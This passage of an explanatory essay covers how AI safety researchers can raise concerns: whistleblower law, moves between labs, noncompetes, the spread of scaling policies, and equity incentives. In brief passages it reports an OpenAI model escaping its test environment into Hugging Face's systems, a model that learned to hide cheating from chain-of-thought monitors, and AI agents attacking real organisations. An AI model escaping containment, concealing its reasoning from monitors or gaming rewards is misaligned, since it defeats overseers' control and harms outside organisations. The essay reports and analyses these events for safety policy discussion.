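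If she works in New York, she would probably be protected, because she wouldn't have to show that a law was broken or that the damage would reach a set threshold. She would normally have to try to alert her employer before going to the agency. She would also need to explain why a cyberattack threatens public health or safety, as it plainly could if it shut down a hospital.

If she works in Paris, the release may be unlawful. She could report the company to the AI Office, arguing that safeguards her colleagues expect to fail don't reduce systemic risk as the AI Act requires. She wouldn't have to be right, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true.

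The federal bill would probably protect her anywhere in the United States. Weak safeguards against a known danger look like a failure "to appropriately respond" to it, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. She would file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, and could sue the company in federal court if she had no final decision after 180 days. If she earned $400,000 a year and won after 18 months without work, her back pay would be $600,000, which the bill would double to $1.2 million before interest and other damages.

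Her position would be weaker if the danger were less concrete. Bullock and Arnold think the bill probably wouldn't cover fears of "highly speculative" future harm, which could exclude some of the signatories' gravest concerns, such as losing control of autonomous AI. But such fears can quickly become specific. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had seen the weakness that made this possible could have described a fairly concrete danger beforehand. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to argue that existing law might not have protected an employee who gave the government such a warning.

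If she gave the test results to a newspaper instead, neither SB 53, New York's law nor the federal bill would protect her. British law protects some disclosures to the press under strict conditions. The EU directive would protect her if she had first reported to an authority and it had taken no appropriate action, usually within three months. It would also protect her if she went public sooner, provided she had reasonable grounds to think there was an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A company can release a model within days of finishing its tests, so she would probably need that exception to warn the public before the launch.

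## What travels when safety researchers change employers?

A researcher whose company cuts a safety test can move to one that still runs it instead of going to a regulator or a newspaper. Safety researchers have moved between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic since at least 2020. Those who move keep their skills and contacts but lose the authority and budget they used to get the test done. The safety norm that spread most widely in those years, publishing a scaling policy, could spread without many researchers moving, because anyone could copy a public document. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first scaling policy, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

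### What a mover can carry

| | Does it travel? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, such as designing a test for dangerous abilities | Yes | An employer can't take back what someone knows how to do |
| Unwritten habits, such as repeating a test whose result looks too good | Partly | New colleagues have to accept them |
| Contacts at other companies | Yes | Friendships and co-authors outlast a job |
| Test results, code and internal documents | No | They belong to the old employer, and confidentiality agreements cover them |
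| Authority to delay a launch | No | It came with the post |
| Staff and computing power | No | The old employer can give them to someone else |
| Written commitments | No | They bind only the company that made them, though others can copy the text |

Jan Leike's career shows that researchers can take their expertise to a new employer, but not their old employer's commitments. At DeepMind he co-wrote a 2017 paper with OpenAI researchers on training an AI system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. He joined OpenAI in 2021 and helped apply the method to language models, which made ChatGPT possible. He took that expertise to Anthropic in May 2024. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team he co-led, but it broke up the team within days of his departure.

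Companies welcomed Leike's method because it made their products better. A researcher who is used to delaying launches will find it harder to persuade a new employer to adopt that practice.

Economists who study how knowledge moves between firms often follow patents. A patent cites earlier patents, so if an engineer changes employer and the new firm starts citing the old firm's patents, some knowledge has probably moved with her. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) applied this method to engineers who left American semiconductor firms for foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to pick up the old firm's knowledge if the engineer worked outside the new employer's core technologies and knew things it didn't. By analogy, an AI company might let a new safety team choose its own methods but resist a rule that can delay a launch, because that rule has to bind the teams that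 build the company's core product.

People also bring more with them when they move together. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) studies star Wall Street financial analysts who changed employers. Their performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years, but those who moved with teammates or to firms with better resources showed no significant decline.

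Knowledge can also flow back to the firm an employee left. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite the patents of firms their staff had left for. OpenAI could learn from Anthropic in the same way, through researchers who moved there. But patents and analysts' rankings measure how well people do technical work, and none of these studies shows whether a mover's new colleagues begin to expect the same safety practices of one another.

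### Noncompetes in California and London

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, which has refused to enforce noncompetes since 1872. Since 2024 it has also voided noncompetes signed elsewhere. Ronald Gilson, a legal scholar, argued in 1999 that the ban helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology firms around Boston because engineers could take their ideas from one company to another.

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, tested part of this argument using a monthly American employment survey. College-educated men in the computer industry changed employers about as often in Silicon Valley as in other Californian computer clusters, and more often than in clusters outside the state, which suggests that state law mattered. But Californians in other industries changed employers no more often than people elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole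 explanation.

Michigan provided a cleaner test in 1985, when its legislators repealed an old statute and, apparently without meaning to, made noncompetes enforceable. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared the state's inventors with those in states that still didn't enforce noncompetes. Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employers, and the effect was strongest for people with narrow specialisms or skills specific to one firm. Safety researchers are often narrow specialists too. In later interviews and a survey, Marx found that engineers with noncompetes were more likely to leave their field temporarily to avoid a lawsuit.

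British courts will enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. In 2023 the government proposed limiting noncompetes to three months, but the limit never became law. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, DeepMind has used them to keep some staff from joining rivals such as OpenAI or Microsoft for months. It has put some senior researchers on garden leave for a full year, paying them but not letting them work. One former employee asked who would want to hire someone who couldn't start for a year. Google said that its terms were in line with the market and that it used noncompetes selectively, according to Business Today's *Amid AI race, Google paying DeepMind staff to do nothing* (2025).

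A safety researcher whose noncompete covers only rivals could still go to METR or a government institute. But on garden leave she can't take any job, so a warning about a model she had worked on might be a year out of date by the time she could test its successor for an outside evaluator.

Noncompetes also weaken researchers' voice inside a company. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a company restores a test it has dropped only if the researcher who objects would otherwise leave, and a noncompete that keeps her out of the field for a year could make leaving worse for her than staying. California's ban on noncompetes therefore gives researchers in San Francisco some bargaining power that their colleagues in London may lack.

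### Who has moved since 2020

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Dario Amodei has since recommended what Hirschman called exit over voice, saying that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it's better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

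The founders took technical knowledge with them as well as concern about safety. Brown was the first author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. McCandlish had worked with Jared Kaplan, another founder, on the research showing how models improve with size. When they left, OpenAI lost some of its most cautious staff and faced a new competitor that knew how to train large models.

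Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both moved to Anthropic in 2024, for different reasons. Leike had publicly accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety. Schulman, who arrived in August, said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported that work. He left after about six months and joined Thinking Machines Lab, a new company run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

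Safety staff moved in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in emotional distress, joined Anthropic in January. In February OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, the job responsible for applying OpenAI's scaling policy. Scandinaro gained authority by moving because OpenAI gave him a post that carried it.

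Others have gone to organisations that test the companies' models. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where Beth Barnes, also from OpenAI, started the evaluation project that became METR. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming a senior scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, the government's model-testing body. Jade Leung went there from OpenAI. Apollo Research, a London organisation that looks for deception in AI models, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Researchers at these organisations can apply one standard to several companies, but each company decides how much access to give them.

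### How to read the talent-flow figures

These names are the ones that reached the press, so they can't show which way most people are going. The best-known figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that says its database covers over 650 million professionals (SignalFire, 2025). It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025).

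Company size could explain part of this. Suppose one company has 2,000 engineers, another has 200, and 5% of each group moves to the other. Then 100 people move one way and 10 the other, a ratio of 10 to 1, even though engineers at both companies are equally likely to switch. SignalFire's researchers acknowledged that a new start-up would naturally attract people from DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team, but still called the scale of the shift striking.

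SignalFire also measured how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Anthropic leads DeepMind by only two percentage points, and the Anthropic employees counted joined when the company was tiny. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) noted that Anthropic's and OpenAI's small headcounts and short histories made their retention hard to assess.

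Zeki Data, a British company, has more recent figures, which Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported in August. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers and executives. It counted how many people each company hired for every one who left:

| Company | Hires per departure | Period | Yearly growth in these jobs |
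|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | About 2, down from about 12 in spring 2023 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

The ratio of hires to departures depends as much on growth as on how many people leave. Suppose two companies each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100. If the first grows to 2,500, it must have hired 1,600 people, a ratio of 16 to 1. If the second grows to 1,100, it hired 200, a ratio of 2 to 1. Combining Zeki's ratios with its growth rates suggests that in 2025 Anthropic lost roughly 7% of the staff it started the year with, and OpenAI roughly 21%. These estimates assume that each company grew at Zeki's yearly rate in 2025, so the true figures could be quite different.

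Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's count, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former staff who spoke to Nolan blamed cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science towards improving Gemini. None of the reasons she lists is about safety. Zeki's and SignalFire's figures show a general drift towards Anthropic, but they don't separate safety researchers from everyone else, so they can't show that people who care about safety moved more than others.

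### How scaling policies spread

Anthropic published the first scaling policy on 19 September 2023, and the others followed over the next two years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy; a week later METR sets out the general idea |
| October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the British government's request |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
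| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; 16 companies promise similar policies at a summit in Seoul |
| December 2025 | METR counts 12 companies with published policies |

Job moves don't seem to explain how this norm spread. OpenAI published its framework only three months after Anthropic, which left little time for someone who had worked on Anthropic's policy to change jobs and write one. OpenAI had also put Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from MIT, in charge of the team responsible. The 12 companies include Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a usual destination for Anthropic's staff.

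Researchers who changed employers mattered more before the first responsible scaling policy appeared. The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, whose staff included people who had left OpenAI. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanks Holden Karnofsky, who funded AI safety work at the time, for help with framing. It proposes that a company say in advance which capabilities its current protections couldn't handle, test for them, and be prepared to pause if it finds them before it has better protections. Anthropic, which was founded by people who knew Christiano from OpenAI, adopted the idea first. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder, so the idea could also have reached the company through him.

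After September 2023, safety frameworks could spread without anyone changing jobs, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was public. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Anthropic (2026) also claims some credit, saying that OpenAI and DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That is fair for OpenAI, but DeepMind took eight months. The similarity is also weak evidence of copying, because a company that had read only METR's proposal would have written much the same thing.

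Governments were pressing for policies at the same time. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. The request covered nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling" (UK Government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). On 26 October OpenAI announced that it was writing a policy. The next day the UK government announced the companies' replies (*Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit.

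The Seoul promise probably explains most of the later policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had published detailed policies before it. Nine other companies published theirs afterwards. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, so at least eight signatories still had no published policy when METR counted in December 2025.

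Most likely, METR supplied the idea, Anthropic showed that a company could adopt it, and the summits gave other companies a date by which they wanted something to publish. Researchers who changed employers helped create the idea but probably did little to spread it.

The norm also became weaker as it spread. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all 12 policies describe safeguards for released models and provide for changes to the policy itself. Nine set conditions for stopping a release, and only eight set conditions for stopping the development of a model. The other four left out a promise that could make a company fall behind its competitors, and Anthropic later gave up most of its own version of that promise.

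### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2023 version allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. METR had recommended such an exception from the start, as long as a company that used it told its staff, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe.

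Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the company's general pledge to pause. The company mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, by then its chief science officer, told Time that making commitments alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

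Anthropic's announcement adds practical reasons. The danger thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low but didn't show that the risk was high. It ran slower studies, but by the time they finished it had more powerful models. Governments had also moved more slowly than it hoped. Some of the safeguards it expected to need may be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND, an American research institute, says that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

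Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models, because announcing that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. Dropping the pledge makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest about the risk, but it also means that acknowledging the risk has fewer consequences.

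Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a very capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if its own safety measures are weaker and it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong ones. A single careless competitor close behind therefore removes the duty to delay. Otherwise, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, though it may not delay a model to do so.

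Anthropic kept the safeguards it had introduced against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Staff will see the full risk reports and can anonymously report breaches of the policy, but they don't vote on it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to protect its mission.

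Karnofsky led the rewrite, according to Williams and Freund. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and the blogger thezvi, who criticizes the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Karnofsky wasn't there when the company made the commitments. So someone who helped develop the norm outside the company later joined it and argued for removing the norm's strictest part. People who bring a practice to a company may be well placed to defend it, but they may also change their minds, and colleagues are more likely to listen when they do.

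Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause alone, and they would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it won't honour. They still worry that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more about their risks. They also say Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was.

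Only part of the norm survived. Anthropic kept testing its models and kept the safeguards it had built, both of which took money and effort. It dropped its pledge to pause after two years and five months, before it ever had to pause. The practice of publishing a policy is more secure now that California's SB 53 requires it of large developers. METR said in 2023 that voluntary scaling policies were no substitute for regulation.

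### A norm carried by co-authorship

Researchers at different companies can also agree on a practice without anyone changing employers. Many recent AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can read it, or have another model read it, for signs that the model is planning to cheat or deceive. Researchers at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that this monitoring worked well, but that when they penalised a model for thinking openly about cheating, it learned to hide those thoughts and kept cheating.

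In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked companies not to accidentally lose the information that models' written reasoning provides. They recommended that developers measure how readable this reasoning is, publish the results, and consider readability when deciding how to train and release a model. Readability could disappear if companies trained models to produce reasoning that looks good or built models that don't reason in words.

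"Chain of Thought Monitorability" had 41 authors, who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Tomek Korbak of the UK institute had worked at Anthropic, and his co-lead, Mikita Balesni, was at Apollo. The other authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before and refused to sign its exit agreement. John Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, endorsed the paper. Earlier job moves probably made the group easier to assemble, since many of the authors had been colleagues.

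A researcher who changes employer loses the authority she had in her old job. Co-authorship avoids this problem. Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, could put their names to the recommendation while staying in the jobs that let them act on it, and no company had to lose safety staff for another to gain them.

The recommendation was also mild. It asked companies only to consider the effect of their decisions, and it committed the authors who signed it, not their employers. At least one company has taken up part of it, since OpenAI published its own tests of how readable its models' reasoning is in December 2025. The recommendation will be hardest to follow if a company finds a training method that makes its models much better but their reasoning unreadable. Outsiders might not learn for months what the company chose to do.

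This route depends on researchers' freedom to publish, which has narrowed at DeepMind. Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the laboratory had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products, which could well include a paper showing that a model hides its reasoning. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research.

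### What it costs when committed staff gather in one place

Hirschman described the general problem in 1970. When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality are often the first to move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people most likely to push for improvement.

Suppose two AI companies each have 100 committed staff, and managers at either will keep a safety test only if at least 80 people would object to losing it. Both companies keep the test. If 40 committed staff then move from the first company to the second, the first has 60 and drops the test, while the second has 140 and still keeps it. The two companies still have 200 committed staff between them, but only one now runs the test.

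The same movement can help if both companies started with too few committed staff. If each has 60, neither runs the test. After 40 people move, one company has 20 and the other has 100, so one of them runs it. People who have no influence where they are therefore have reason to gather in one place, as Amodei thought when he left OpenAI. Leaving does damage when a company had just enough committed staff to make a difference. A researcher deciding whether to leave usually can't tell which situation she is in, because managers don't say how many objections would change their minds.

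Anthropic's rewrite of its policy shows another drawback of these moves. The company now says it can't keep its strictest promise unless its competitors are careful too, but some of the people best placed to make OpenAI more careful had left to found or join Anthropic. We can't know whether OpenAI would have had stronger safeguards if they had stayed, or whether management would have ignored them, as Leike believed it was already ignoring his team. Gathering careful people in one company works only if that company can influence the rest, and Anthropic has given up part of its policy because it doubts that it can.

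Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, compared the two when he quit the industry in September 2026. According to Financial Express (2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but they believed no one else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade, but said the company was trying its best. Coxon's comparison is one person's impression, and he spent less than a year at Anthropic. If he is right, concentrating people who take the danger seriously doesn't by itself slow a company down.

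Contacts between labs can repair some of the damage. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models for dangerous behaviour, such as helping with misuse. Both published their findings, but neither could delay the other's next launch.

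## Do staff who own equity speak up less?

A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic who resigns over a cancelled safety test may give up several million dollars in unvested shares. Studies of accounting fraud at American companies suggest, but don't prove, that large equity grants make ordinary employees less likely to speak up. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI companies. The evidence there is mostly about timing, especially in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff revolted against their board while a sale of their shares was pending.

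### How equity pays

AI companies pay researchers in both salary and equity, and at the most successful companies the equity can be worth far more. Anthropic has granted many stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price set on the day of the grant. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, the average price on its outstanding options was $2.89. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, so an option at that average price was then worth about $80. Anthropic also grants restricted stock units, which are promises to give employees shares once they have worked there long enough.

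Equity usually vests over about four years, and someone who leaves normally loses the part that hasn't vested. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options had a paper gain of $98.2 billion, of which $50.1 billion had vested. If every employee had resigned that day, they would have lost about $48 billion.

Before a public offering, staff mostly depend on tender offers to sell their vested shares. In Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer, current and former employees and other selected shareholders sold about $4.66 billion of stock at $25.91 a share. Anyone who sold then had money to live on if they quit, but the same shares would have sold for more than three times as much in November.

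A public offering gradually replaces these occasional sales with a daily market. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most will need a trading plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Once the restrictions end, a listed company can't choose which former employees get to sell, the way OpenAI could when it pressed a departing employee to sign its exit agreement.

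### Why a stake could quiet people or free them

Suppose an Anthropic employee holds options on 100,000 shares at $2.89, half of them vested. At $83 a share, each half is worth about $4 million. She is considering telling a newspaper that the company has cut a safety test. If the story lowered the share price by 5%, she would lose about $415,000 on paper. If the company dismissed her, she would lose the unvested half. Dismissal would therefore cost her about ten times as much as the fall in share price, and most stories would move the price by less than 5%.

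Dismissal is a realistic fear. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *Journal of Finance*, 2010) examined cases in which employees exposed frauds under their own names. In 82% of them, the employees said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

Equity that a researcher has already turned into cash has the opposite effect to unvested equity. She keeps the cash whatever she says, and someone with $10 million in the bank can lose $4 million more easily than someone with a mortgage. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, unvested equity makes leaving a worse option and savings make it a better one. A researcher in the game objects only if her threat to leave is credible but leaving is not too tempting. Some wealth may therefore help researchers speak up, but a great deal of it may only make it easier for them to leave.

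Shareholders also have a reason to want problems found. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a conference paper, sets out the argument that shares gain long-term value partly because someone stops abuses before they get out of control. If an AI company's model caused a disaster, its employees' shares would be worth much less. But this only motivates people who expect to still hold their shares when the disaster happens. The paper also cites an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), who found that paying people in stock they were free to sell made whistleblowing less likely.

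A stand on principle does not always lower a company's share price. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 and lost military business because of it. Investors paid $25.91 a share in February and $58.90 in May, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. In August a federal court ruled that the government's "supply chain risk" label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Fast-growing sales probably explain most of the rise, and they may have hidden some damage from the dispute. Also, an employee who accuses the company of carelessness, unlike one who supports its public stand, attacks the reputation for caution that investors have paid for.

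### What studies of accounting fraud found

Companies usually falsify their accounts to raise their share price, so employees with options gain as long as nobody exposes the misreporting. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether such companies give more options to employees below the top executives. They studied 663 companies that faced 784 shareholder actions over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. They compared these companies with others that faced no such action, and with the same companies in years without violations.

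The misreporting companies granted ordinary employees options averaging 2.49% of total shares between the start of a violation and its discovery, while the comparison companies granted 1.62%. Fortune (2017) reported a smaller difference, 14% more options during periods of alleged misreporting, but seems to use a different comparison. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

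Call and colleagues concluded that managers had an incentive to discourage whistleblowing and that their option grants were consistent with that incentive. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan (2016) called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. Companies did not grant the options at random, so a company whose share price is rising on false figures may be hiring fast and paying people in overpriced stock without intending to keep them quiet. The data also can't show whether an employee complained to a manager and got the figures corrected.

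*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that when companies increased ordinary employees' options, they also managed their earnings more, by changing real business decisions, such as when to spend money, rather than accounting entries. The paper tested two of the alternative explanations, a shortage of cash and an overvalued share price, and found that neither accounted for its results.

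This is the closest parallel to AI safety in this research. Cutting a safety test from two weeks to an afternoon is also a business decision that improves short-term results and is hard for outsiders to detect. The effect was weaker at companies under closer monitoring. Holderness and colleagues added, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), that monitors seem to pay more attention to a company's reporting when its ordinary employees receive large equity grants. Outside evaluators could provide similar monitoring of AI companies if the companies gave them access.

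Dyck and colleagues studied all 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than any other group, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). The SEC exposed about 7%. The exact shares depend on how the cases are sorted, and the employees' share was 19% in their 2007 draft.

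Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds where the law offered them money for doing so. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Because health care companies regularly bill the government, their staff can often use the Act. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. Health care may differ in other ways, but this suggests that large sums of money affect who speaks up.

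These studies concern fraud, which is illegal and was eventually proven. A researcher who thinks a lawful model needs more testing has no lawsuit to join and no reward to collect, so her financial incentives all favor keeping quiet. By analogy, equity should discourage her more than it discourages an accountant who finds false invoices. However, she may be more willing to speak up if she believes the model could kill everyone, a fear few accountants have about their employer's product.

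### The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, about 500 employees signed a letter telling the board to reinstate him and resign, and more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. They wrote that they might otherwise join Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs and whose chief technology officer promised to match their pay. Within five days of his removal, Altman had his job back and most of the directors had agreed to leave.

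The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation in a sale earlier that year. Altman's removal put the purchase in doubt, but it went ahead in early 2024 after his return. Vested units worth $2 million at the new price would have been worth about $670,000 at the old one, and perhaps nothing if everyone had left for Microsoft.

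Business Insider reported in December 2023 that long-serving staff with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and called colleagues late at night to ask them to sign. Some employees told the site that they had felt pressured to sign and that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft.

But the share sale alone can't explain why nearly everyone signed. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, so at least half of its staff had joined within the year. On the vesting schedule described earlier, they hadn't yet earned any units to sell. Even if everyone who didn't sign was a newcomer, more than 300 newcomers must have signed. They still had money at stake, since a collapse would have made their future equity worthless.

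The board had also given its staff little reason to trust it. It never explained its decision in any detail, even when the company seemed about to fall apart. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman, then said he regretted it and signed the letter. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, signed it too. Even an employee with no equity might reasonably have signed after watching the people who knew most change sides.

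Loyalty and fear are harder to separate as reasons for signing the letter. Altman had hired many of the signatories and was popular with them. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, said in 2024 that employees had come to believe the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that some were afraid to oppose him. She wanted to defend the board's decision, but Business Insider's reporting fits part of what she said. As more colleagues signed, anyone who refused would soon have stood out.

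The timing is consistent with a financial motive, but also with the other explanations. Comparing signing rates among people with large and small stakes might separate them, but so few people refused to sign that the comparison would show little. The episode does show that equity needn't make staff quiet. OpenAI's employees spoke up more forcefully than the Maven protesters had, with a credible threat to leave, but what they demanded was in line with their financial interest. It is much less clear that they would have done so against that interest.

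It's also unclear whether they were overriding a decision about safety. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, but a law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that Altman's removal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety.

### Bigger offers and earlier vesting

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to hire leading researchers from its rivals. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, while the company's managers said sums of that size were for a very few senior people. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted about $250 million over four years.

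In August 2025 OpenAI responded by promising special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, including some who worked on safety. It would pay the bonuses in instalments over two years, so anyone who left early would lose part of the money. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would not match individual offers, because it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague.

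OpenAI also let new employees earn equity sooner. Many companies have a vesting "cliff", an initial period, traditionally a year, in which someone who leaves gets no equity. OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company wanted recruits to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they had earned any equity. OpenAI probably meant risks on ambitious projects, but the change also protects a recruit who objects to a launch. If she has a $2 million grant that vests monthly over four years and the company dismisses her after five months, she now keeps about $208,000 and loses the other $1.8 million. Under the one-year or six-month cliff, she would have kept nothing.

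The main changes pull in different directions:

| Date | Change | Effect on someone thinking of objecting |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI halves its one-year cliff | A new recruit has less to lose |
| August 2025 | OpenAI promises about 1,000 staff bonuses over two years | They lose more by leaving |
| October 2025 | Current and former OpenAI staff sell $6.6 billion of shares | Sellers have more savings |
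| December 2025 | OpenAI abolishes the cliff | A new recruit has less to lose |
| April 2026 | Anthropic holds its $4.66 billion tender offer | Sellers have more savings |
| November 2026 | Anthropic goes public | Vested shares are easier to sell, and unvested shares are worth more |

The right-hand column is inferred from how the payments work, and nobody has measured whether people behaved that way. Researchers did become more outspoken in 2026, after the share sales, as we would expect if savings made it easier to speak. But AI agents also broke out of their test environments and attacked real organisations that year, which would have alarmed researchers regardless of their savings.

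Individual cases don't settle the question either. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested, so the prospect of losing a large sum doesn't stop everyone. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but he also defended the company, so his remark didn't put him at odds with his managers.

### Anthropic after its public offering

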